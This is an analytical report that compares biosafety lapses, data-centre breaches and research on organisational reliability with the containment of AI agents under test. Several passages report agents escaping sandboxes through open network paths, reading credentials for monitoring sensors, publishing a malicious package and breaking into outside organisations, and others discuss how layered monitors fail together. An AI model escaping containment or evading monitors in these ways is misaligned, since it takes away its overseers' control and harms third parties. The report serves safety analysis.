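Individual laboratories have sometimes failed to learn from their own accidents. A researcher at the University of New Mexico had an anthrax incident in 2003, and the same laboratory had another incident in 2004. At Texas A&M University, a professor invented a "foolproof" chamber for experiments with airborne pathogens, and in 2006 a researcher caught brucellosis while cleaning it. Chambers of the same design were involved in exposures at two other universities that year. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), written for the policy institute Chatham House, concludes that accidents still happen regularly despite decades of stricter controls, and that avoidable human error causes most of them.

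### An estimate of the chance of escape

Klotz cites an estimate, circulated at a 2017 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, for laboratories that work on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. It puts the chance that at least one of ten such laboratories releases the virus into the community within ten years at about 20 per cent. Ten laboratories over ten years make 100 laboratory-years. If p is the chance of a release in one laboratory-year, and every laboratory-year is alike and independent, then

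1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.20,

p = 1 − 0.80^(1/100) ≈ 0.0022.

That is about 0.22 per cent a year, or one release in every 450 laboratory-years.

The calculation used Select Agent reports from 2004 to 2010. Klotz says that the NIH reports, which are fewer and come from the same country, imply a probability five to ten times higher. If that factor applies to the yearly chance, the ten-year figure rises from 20 per cent to between 67 and 90 per cent.

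Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose Rotterdam laboratory created one of these viruses, argued in 2015 that the laboratory's design and working rules should reduce human error. Only experienced, extensively trained staff may enter, and they handle animals in pairs. Klotz, a critic of this research, replies that the laboratories in the NIH reports described similar training and still had infections. But Klotz grants that working in pairs is a good idea and that the NIH reports rarely mention it. If working in pairs helps as much as Fouchier hopes, an average from other laboratories overstates the risk in Rotterdam.

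Klotz's estimate also assumes that human error hardly depends on the pathogen or the biosafety level, since almost no data exist on escapes of the viruses in question. People may be more careful with a virus that could start a pandemic. Blacksell and colleagues found far fewer infections with the more dangerous groups of pathogens, but fewer people handle those, so the comparison doesn't show whether greater care is a reason.

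If 181 US organisations had worked at level 3 every year from 2003 to 2024, the estimated rate of 0.22 per cent would imply about nine releases. The Select Agent Program knows of no illness among the public. But Klotz is concerned with workers who go home without anyone realising they are infected. Such a worker could easily infect nobody, because many of the listed pathogens, including anthrax, rarely pass from one person to another. The absence of outbreaks is therefore weak evidence against the estimate, and even weaker evidence about a flu virus that spreads through the air.

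Klotz adds that a release of such a virus might start a pandemic about 15 per cent of the time. Multiplying this by the 20 per cent gives a 3 per cent chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories in ten years. Both inputs are so uncertain that the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel is between the live anthrax and Irregular's test environments. Dugway believed its samples were dead, Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, and both relied on a step that someone was supposed to have carried out. To check the result directly, a laboratory can try to grow bacteria from a sample before shipping it, and an AI company can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before starting a test.

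Safeguards need repeated checks because they can become inadequate over time. The pipes at Pirbright were presumably sound when they were new, and the disinfectant at Lanzhou worked until it expired. Similarly, AISI's decision to give agents internet access suited earlier models better than the ones that misused that access.

Some Canadian laboratory workers were exposed to a dangerous organism when they opened cultures on an ordinary bench, not knowing that the plates held it. Their precautions suited what they thought they were handling. AI testers face this problem whenever they evaluate a new model, because they must choose the sandbox before they know what the model can do.

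The comparison is much less useful for judging what happens after an opening appears, because a pathogen does not search for openings. Most biological releases cause no infection. Of the 639 US reports from 2004 to 2010, 11 (1.7 per cent) involved an infection. Mythos 5, by contrast, took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs at AISI. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough illustration.

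Pathogens reproduce, which makes them more dangerous than today's agents in one respect. In 1977 an influenza strain that had circulated around 1950 reappeared and infected millions of people. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action brought it back, though it may have come from a laboratory, a vaccine trial or a deliberate release. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, depended on the company's computers, and the busiest phase of the Hugging Face attack ended when a large share of their runs stopped. An agent that could copy its model weights to other machines and run there would no longer depend on its developer's computers.

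Doctors can also often treat an exposure before it becomes an illness. In 2024, US laboratories offered check-ups, monitoring or preventive drugs to 945 people after releases, and none of them fell ill. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't recall data that an AI agent has copied elsewhere.

Biologists also have an advantage in that their hazards mostly stay the same. Anthrax spores pass through a filter no more easily than they did in 1979, so a laboratory that finds a reliable procedure can keep using it and make small corrections over decades. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a sandbox that contained the previous model may fail with the new one.

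## Breaches of data centres and AI companies

Laboratory escapes can't show what a capable adversary does with other people's mistakes, but break-ins at computing facilities can.

### What the yearly counts measure

The telecoms company Verizon collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, which the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines as incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party.

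Verizon found a "human element" in 62 per cent of the breaches. The term is much broader than the "human error" that biologists blame for a similar share of laboratory accidents, because it covers anything a person did without malice that contributed to the breach, including falling for a trick. Verizon has excluded malicious insiders since the 2024 edition, which SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) summarises. The security company DomainTools (2025) reproduces a breakdown from the 2025 edition: credential abuse 32 per cent, social actions such as phishing 23 per cent, errors 14 per cent and interaction with malware 7 per cent, with some overlap. So most of the "human element" consists of attackers stealing passwords or deceiving people.

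Verizon counts breaches caused by the victim's own slips separately, as "Miscellaneous Errors". There were 1,750 of them, about 8 per cent of all breaches, down from 25 per cent two editions earlier. The most common kinds were data sent to the wrong person, misconfigurations and lost items. The fall in share is weak evidence that people have become more careful, because Verizon has also increased its bulk collection of data on extortion and espionage campaigns, which adds attacks to the total without adding slips.

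Verizon also defines misconfiguration narrowly, as putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. The open network path at Irregular probably would not count, because it let agents out but did not expose a data store.

Attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws. This was how 31 per cent of the breaches that did not begin with an error or an insider's misuse started, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Many of the flaws were old, so the rise does not necessarily mean that skill now matters more than carelessness. Of the flaws that attackers exploit almost daily, about 80 per cent date from before 2024. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogues flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws on their systems, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

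In each of the four years Verizon compared, 60 to 70 per cent of the catalogued flaws were still open a week after detection, even at mature organisations, so it would be unfair to blame all of this on negligence. There may be a practical limit to how fast anyone can patch, and an attacker who needs less than a week can get in before a well-run company has finished patching.

Suppliers played a part in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 30 per cent. The number of weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months to fall by half. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same difficulty with Irregular, because each depended on settings that another company controlled.

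Data centres also fail without any attacker. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), written for the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, generally treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, because even an equipment failure, such as a generator not starting, may result from poor maintenance. Of 220 survey respondents, 92 per cent said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, and about three in ten called it a major contributor. The most common form was staff failing to follow established procedures. Donnellan and colleagues distinguish configuration issues, meaning incorrect settings or changes, from defects in the software itself, but they acknowledge that it is often hard to tell which caused an outage.

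The figures of 8, 62 and 92 per cent can all be right, because they measure different things. None of them measures how many failures a careful organisation would have prevented, and the optimistic view of AI containment depends on that number.

Outages are also a poor guide to containment, because a power loss doesn't let anything out of a data centre. They do show how much operators can reduce a type of failure that costs them money every time. In 2020, 74 per cent of operators reported an impactful outage in the previous three years. By 2025 that had fallen to 50 per cent, although the improvement has slowed.

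### A signing key that should have expired

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs how they did it. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government.

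The group had stolen a signing key. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a token, which is a piece of data that proves who the user is. The system signs the token with a secret key, and anyone who holds that key can make tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords.

Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its system for business customers replaced old keys automatically, but staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had no alarm for active keys that were too old. Microsoft had removed a security measure because it interfered with the service, much as AI testers loosened their sandboxes so that agents could do their tasks.

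A consumer key should still have opened only consumer accounts. But at customers' request, Microsoft had introduced a common service that listed the valid keys for both consumer and business systems, and it had not properly updated the software that distinguished between the two kinds. As a result, the old consumer key also worked on business email, and Microsoft did not know this.

Microsoft also does not know how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including one in which the attackers had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. That idea may sound less remote since Anthropic and OpenAI reported new cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. The theft may also stem from an earlier break-in. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks and gave one of Affirmed's engineers a corporate login, without noticing that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's computer.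 The group used that computer to enter Microsoft's network in 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

The US State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion on 15 June. It had paid for a premium service that logged access to mailboxes, and its security staff had written an alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", to search the log. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged this time could have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the next day. Few if any of the other victims had paid for the log. Microsoft had not detected the intrusion itself, and the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

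The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". This is convincing even though nobody knows how the group stole the 2016 key, because the group could not have used it in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule. The board also found that other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, so it wasn't judging Microsoft only with hindsight.

The attackers' skill also mattered. The FBI and CISA considered the group, Storm-0558, highly sophisticated, particularly in its knowledge of identity systems. Less skilled attackers might never have discovered that a consumer key gave access to business accounts. Together, the old key and a faulty check gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. Microsoft thinks the group chose its targets selectively, partly to avoid detection, so the number of victims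 depended more on what the group wanted than on any barrier.

### Networks with no internet connection

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to any network that is connected to it. This removes the kind of opening that let agents out at Irregular, but attackers have still got into air-gapped networks.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, including digital access to air-gapped networks. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if several experts said that secret cases existed, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38.

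Engineers still have to bring software updates, replacement parts and laptops into an isolated network, and any of these can carry malicious code. RAND mentions a 180-dollar USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The control systems there were not connected to the internet, and most analysts think the worm arrived on portable drives. Information can also leave an isolated network through staff or through signals that equipment gives off, which are a physical version of Lampson's covert channels.

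These cases show that attackers can cross an air gap, but not how often they succeed. Nobody publishes a list of the isolated networks that withstood attacks, but many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The successful attacks may also have needed a government that could spend years on one target. If so, an air gap would still stop most other attackers.

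A spy who wants data from an isolated network has to cross the gap twice, once to get in and once to bring the data out. An agent under test only has to get out, because its operators put it inside. But the spy can study the staff, suppliers and equipment beforehand, whereas an agent with no outside connection has only what it learned in training and what it can find on the machines around it.

### RAND's five levels

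RAND wrote its study to help companies protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
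| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 methods was for each class of attacker, and used the ratings to decide which safeguards belonged at each level. A safeguard against a method goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for states.

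The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try, as it does when a company runs many tests. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 rest on less certain judgments than those for the lower levels.

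Several of the 38 methods depend on ordinary errors, such as exposed passwords, unpatched software, incorrect settings and forgotten copies of sensitive data. OpenAI's agents used some of these in July 2026. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, now heads Irregular, whose test environments had openings of this kind. Evidently, a company can leave such openings even when it has expert knowledge of them.

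Companies do not say publicly which level they have reached. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put every company below SL3, so none could expect to stop a criminal syndicate or a determined insider. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on parts of SL4. Both are outside judgments, and neither puts any company close to SL5.

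SL5 will take years to reach. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first issued in May, focuses on measures that companies must plan long in advance, such as new buildings, hardware purchases and staff capabilities. It warns that work must start now to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Some of its requirements differ significantly from current practice, even though leading AI companies helped develop it.

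Private companies probably can't reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 needs air-gapped sites at secure locations and counterintelligence support, which only a government can provide. It also argues that companies have too little incentive to invest, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, personnel and facility security. The programme would protect against most attackers and give the United States the option of SL5 if it became strategically important.

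These proposals come from people who want more spending on AI security and so have a reason to emphasise the gap. But the argument from incentives also fits the 2026 lapses, in which companies that had no part in the tests suffered much of the harm.

### Leaks and intrusions at AI companies

RAND counts one irreversible leak of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. It cites press reports on a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and on a leak that the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed in January 2024. Such leaks are irreversible because better security cannot recover copies that are already circulating.

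In April 2026, outsiders reportedly got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor. A developer can cut off outsiders who use a model on its servers, which it couldn't do if they had stolen the weights. Until it does, they can use the abilities that led the developer to restrict the model.

In October, Cathedral, a security start-up, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme for outsiders who look for flaws. Cathedral said that it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet, a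 trade publication, reported both accounts in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

The two companies agree that outsiders got in, but disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral was allowed to do it. The intrusion came about six months after Anthropic began its large security effort. That effort may well have protected the weights, which Anthropic had more reason to guard than salary records, but it did not stop outsiders from getting in through a supplier.

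On 9 October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

A hidden recorder could capture a company's methods for developing models, though it would be of little use for stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier study's approach to these methods and finds 44 ways to steal them. The knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company can't secure it as a single file. Some of it can leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen.

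Two of the three 2026 cases involved a supplier, and the third involved an alleged insider. None is known to have needed a new software flaw. Three cases are far too few to calculate a rate, and companies have little reason to publicise others.

### When the adversary starts inside

Many of the measures that protect against outside attackers would also help to contain an AI system. Short-lived credentials, separate networks and monitored logs would have hindered both Storm-0558 and OpenAI's agents. A company that can't list its own passwords and connections will have trouble both stopping attackers and containing a system, so a low security level is a bad sign for containment.

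A high security level is less reassuring against an agent under test, because the agent starts inside the system. An outsider must find a way to run unauthorised code on the victim's machines, which is the first category on RAND's list, but an agent may already have permission to run code there. The closest human equivalent is an employee with a professional hacker's skills, and RAND's experts generally agreed that even ordinary insiders were a significant source of risk. But seven of the 38 methods on the list involve physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover, and an agent would need human help with those.

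A defence designed to protect weights may also do little to stop an agent from acting. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage because theft on that scale is easier to notice or prevent. Suppose that a company limits all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second. Copying one terabyte would then take

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds,

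or about 11.6 days. A 100-byte password would get out in a ten-thousandth of a second. The limit gives guards more than a week to notice a theft of the weights, but it would hardly slow an agent that was logging in to a stranger's server or, like Mythos 5, publishing a small malicious package.

Operators have some advantages over an agent that Microsoft didn't have over Storm-0558. They own the computers the agent runs on, so they can record every command and stop it at any moment. They can often read its reasoning too. RAND assumes that a company must keep its models online for customers, which makes isolation harder. A test doesn't need to serve customers, so if the task doesn't need the internet, the company can run it on a network with no outside connections.

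These advantages make it hard to translate RAND's levels directly into containment levels. But if a future system could hack as well as a leading state's best teams, an operator would be unwise to plan for much less protection than SL5 requires against those teams, because the system would already be inside the outer defences.

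## Whether organisations can make such errors rare

Most of the lapses in AI tests began with human error, and the optimistic view depends on companies making far fewer such errors. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether an organisation that runs a dangerous technology can keep them rare for years.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, started from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two properties of technologies, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means the parts of a system affect each other in ways its operators did not plan and can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later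 have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, however hard people try to be safe. He thought people should not build such a system if that accident would be catastrophic.

Perrow did not expect extra safety devices to help much, because each one makes the system more complex. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an additional safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

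Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others replied with examples of organisations that seemed to manage what Perrow thought impossible. They studied two aircraft carriers, fire-fighting teams, US air traffic control and the management of electricity grids. In these "high-reliability organisations" they found leaders who gave safety as much weight as performance, backups for people as well as equipment, and a habit of learning from near misses. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Because such organisations can't safely learn by trial and error, Weick wrote, they rely on simulations, stories and imagination.

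Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the two schools studied different kinds of system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. La Porte and a colleague wrote that the people in the organisations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". This is fair evidence that discipline works with a familiar technology, but much weaker evidence that it would work for people testing a new AI model, who are still finding out what it can do.

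Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would meet this standard. Anthropic certainly would, with 141,006 test runs and no catastrophe, even though six of those runs involved break-ins at real organisations.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered backups and neglected other remedies. Engineers can often remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between its parts. For example, an AI company could give each test its own package server, or no network access.

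Perrow's theory fits the Hugging Face incident well. One server connected sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and the people who responded did not understand what was passing between the sandboxes. The theory is a poor fit for the cases at Irregular, which required only an open path that somebody could have checked, rather than an unforeseeable interaction. Most of the year's lapses were therefore not "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, and his argument gives no reason to think they were inevitable.

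### Nuclear weapons and the space shuttle

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on US nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the safety record looked excellent. Sagan found a hidden history of close calls in formerly classified archives and described it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

One of his cases is a bomber that crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland in 1968 with nuclear weapons on board. It had been circling the base as a safeguard, so that commanders could tell a fault from an attack if the missile-warning radar there went silent. If it had crashed onto the base, they might have lost the radar and the backup at once and mistaken the accident for an attack.

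Sagan sided mostly with Perrow. The abstract of his conference paper, *Limits of safety*, gives three factors that limit how safe organisations that manage nuclear weapons can be. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. People protect their own part of the organisation, which limits what anyone learns from a near-accident.

None of these close calls ended in a nuclear explosion. A member of the high-reliability school could credit the safeguards, while Sagan would give more of the credit to luck. The archives can't show how much was luck, but they show that an organisation with a clean public record can have had many near misses. The same may be true of an AI company that has reported no lapses.

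Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied how an organisation can drift into danger while following its own rules. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known about damage to the rings for years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they would work out what had gone wrong and fix it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. At each review, NASA compared the latest damage with what it had accepted before, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it.

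Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In *Risk in the rules*, a Times Higher Education interview, she recalled finding that apparent violations had complied with NASA's rules. If she is right, stricter enforcement would not have saved the crew. NASA did not eliminate the problem after the disaster. The new preface to Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015) describes a similar process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

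AISI carried over its decision on internet access from weaker models, which looks like a mild case of the same thing. OpenAI's case is less clear because different people saw the agents' message board in May and in June. That looks more like a failure to pass on a warning than a group growing used to one.

### How much safer flying and nuclear power became

The best evidence that organisations can make such errors rare comes from safety statistics in two industries, commercial aviation and nuclear power. MIT News' *Study* reports research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra on airline passengers' risk of death per boarding. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts fatal accidents to Western-built jets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) covers American airlines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact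 Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* counts automatic shutdowns and events with serious safety implications at nuclear plants.

The last column of the table gives the time each risk took to halve, assuming that it fell at a steady rate:

halving time = years × ln 2 ÷ ln(start ÷ end).

| Measure | Start | End | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per passenger boarding, worldwide (MIT News) | 1 in 350,000 (1968–77) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–22) | about 9 years |
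| Fatal jet accidents per million flights, worldwide (Airbus) | 0.39 (2005) | 0.09 (2025) | about 9.5 years |
| Fatality risk on US airlines (FAA) | 100 (1998, as an index) | 17 (2008) | about 4 years |
| Automatic shutdowns of US reactors per year (NRC) | over 500 (1985) | about 50 (2007) | about 6.5 years |
| Significant events per US reactor per year (NRC) | almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) | just under 5 years |

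Rates for single years can mislead. Airbus leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Including it would raise the 2025 rate from 0.09 to about 0.11. Ten-year averages are more reliable, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate was 60 per cent lower in the last decade than in the one before. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses a wider definition that includes turboprops and counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

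Part of the gain came from equipment that keeps ordinary mistakes from causing crashes. In the 1980s airliners got better navigation displays and, later, a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. According to Airbus, crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87 per cent rarer in that generation of jets than in the one before. Airbus has an interest in crediting new aircraft, and airlines that buy them may also train their pilots better, but it is hard to attribute such a large fall entirely to training.

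The aviation industry also got better at learning about mistakes. In the late 1990s the FAA began to let pilots, mechanics and controllers report their own errors without punishment. In 2017 a crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway at an airport with no control tower, and reported it to the FAA. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew could see only the taxiway lights. If they hadn't reported it, another crew might have made the same mistake.

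In 1997 the FAA and the aviation industry formed a joint safety team to cut the risk of fatal accidents in the United States by 80 per cent in ten years, a goal many observers thought was out of reach. AeroSafety World (2007) reported a fall of 73 per cent. The team pooled data from many airlines, which revealed problems that a single airline might have missed. For example, it learned that false ground-proximity warnings were so frequent that pilots were starting to discount the warnings, and it worked out how to reduce the false alarms.

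Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a US inquiry into the 2010 spill, a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other plants, inspects each plant every two years. Each inspection takes five to six weeks, including two on site. INPO circulates the useful lessons to the rest of the industry without naming the plant. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities accepted this because they recognised that one company's conduct affects all of them. The regulator also became stricter and stationed at least two inspectors at every site.

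Fewer shutdowns also made plants more money. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that the median plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 2000, while its output rose from 62.7 to 91.1 per cent of its maximum. The institute is the industry's trade body and has an interest in showing that safety pays, but in this case it clearly did. An AI company gets no such financial reward for stopping a test.

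Progress seems to have slowed since then. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* lists 464 automatic shutdowns since 2011, roughly 30 a year, compared with about 50 in 2007.

Aviation's remedies have not reached every country either. MIT News reports that passengers in the countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die as those in the safest countries. Old aircraft and poor airports may explain some of this. But the safest countries have published what they do for decades, and a gap that wide suggests that countries can know a remedy without applying it.

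The US Navy shows that reform can also work quickly. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up a certification scheme called SUBSAFE in 54 days. When the National Commission reported almost five decades later, no certified submarine had been lost. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 15. Sturdier submarines probably account for some of the difference.

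SUBSAFE also divides authority. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority checks compliance. At an AI company, a similar rule would stop the team that wants the test results from deciding whether to restart the test.

### What a second layer is worth

A company that can't eliminate errors can put one safeguard behind another. If a sandbox and the monitor behind it each fail in one test out of 100, and they fail independently, both will fail in one test out of 10,000 on average.

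Real safeguards are rarely so independent. On one flight from Miami, a Lockheed L-1011 lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off three newly fitted oil plugs. Having three engines is a good defence against a worn part in one of them, but not against the same maintenance mistake on all three.

Engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. Let q be the chance that a layer fails. The model attributes a fraction β of its failures to causes that disable every layer at once, and the remaining 1 − β to causes that affect that layer alone. Both layers fail if the shared cause strikes, or if two separate failures happen to coincide. To a close approximation, the chance of this is

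P = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If a tenth of failures share a cause, then

P = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

which is about one in 900. The second layer still helps, since a single layer would fail once in 100 tests, but the pair is about 11 times worse than the simple multiplication suggested. Over the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, independent layers would fail together about 14 times. Layers with this much in common would do so about 150 times.

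A third layer of the same quality would hardly change the answer, because the shared cause would disable that one too:

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001.

With only two layers, cutting β from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the rate to about one in 5,000. A company with money for one more improvement may therefore do better to separate its existing safeguards from one another than to buy another safeguard.

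The figure of one tenth is an assumption, and nobody has measured the right figure for an AI sandbox. Even for conventional control software, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, look for shared features that could make programs fail together. In nuclear plants, where engineers have decades of data, the NRC finds that the potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency.

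The lapses of 2026 suggest that β was high. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all depended on Irregular's settings. At OpenAI, agents that had got through the package server then read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so a weakness in one layer exposed another. The model also treats β as fixed, which may be too optimistic if the contained system is looking for weaknesses the layers share.

### What AI developers have to learn from

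Boeing counts 2,219 accidents to commercial jets since 1959, of which 645 were fatal. AI developers have had eight well-documented containment incidents in a year, six of them from one contractor's test environments.

The count understates what companies could learn, because they also have near misses and keep far better records of them than an airline can. An AI company can keep every command an agent gave and much of its written reasoning, while a flight recorder preserves some measurements and the last stretch of cockpit conversation.

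AI companies lack a routine way to pool these records. Rivals know of the misconfigured sandboxes in Anthropic's internal tests only because Anthropic chose to mention them. METR's review of agents inside four companies is the nearest thing to an INPO inspection, but the companies could have declined it. The National Commission thought self-policing was useful only alongside a government regulator. It cites a US programme that, from 2004, left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

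AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. The newest generation of jets entered service in 1988, yet it made only 59 per cent of flights in 2025. Pilots and mechanics thus had decades to learn each design, whereas AI testers get a few months with each model. Some lessons still carry over between models, such as the need to test the network before a run and to tell the person who can stop the run what others have seen.

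Companies can compete and still be cautious. Airlines compete hard but share safety data, partly because a crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI companies have shown some of the same caution. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI has paused training its most capable models twice. But both companies acted after a public embarrassment. It would be harder to act cautiously when there has been no recent embarrassment and a rival's release is approaching.

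NASA faced this pressure even without a commercial rival. Before the Columbia accident, it gave all its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station, while its managers kept saying that safety came first. It had also come to rely heavily on contractors. Dulac and colleagues quote an observation that people find it harder to bring bad news when their firm could lose the customer. A firm that an AI company hires to run its tests has the same incentive, although Irregular did report one incident to OpenAI.

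Companies may have little time to make such errors rare. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 per cent. Both forecasts are uncertain, and neither is about a system that could defeat a good sandbox. If companies do have two years, their errors per test would fall by 14 to 30 per cent at the rates in the table. Even with a 30 per cent fall, running 43 per cent more tests would return the total number of errors to its starting level.

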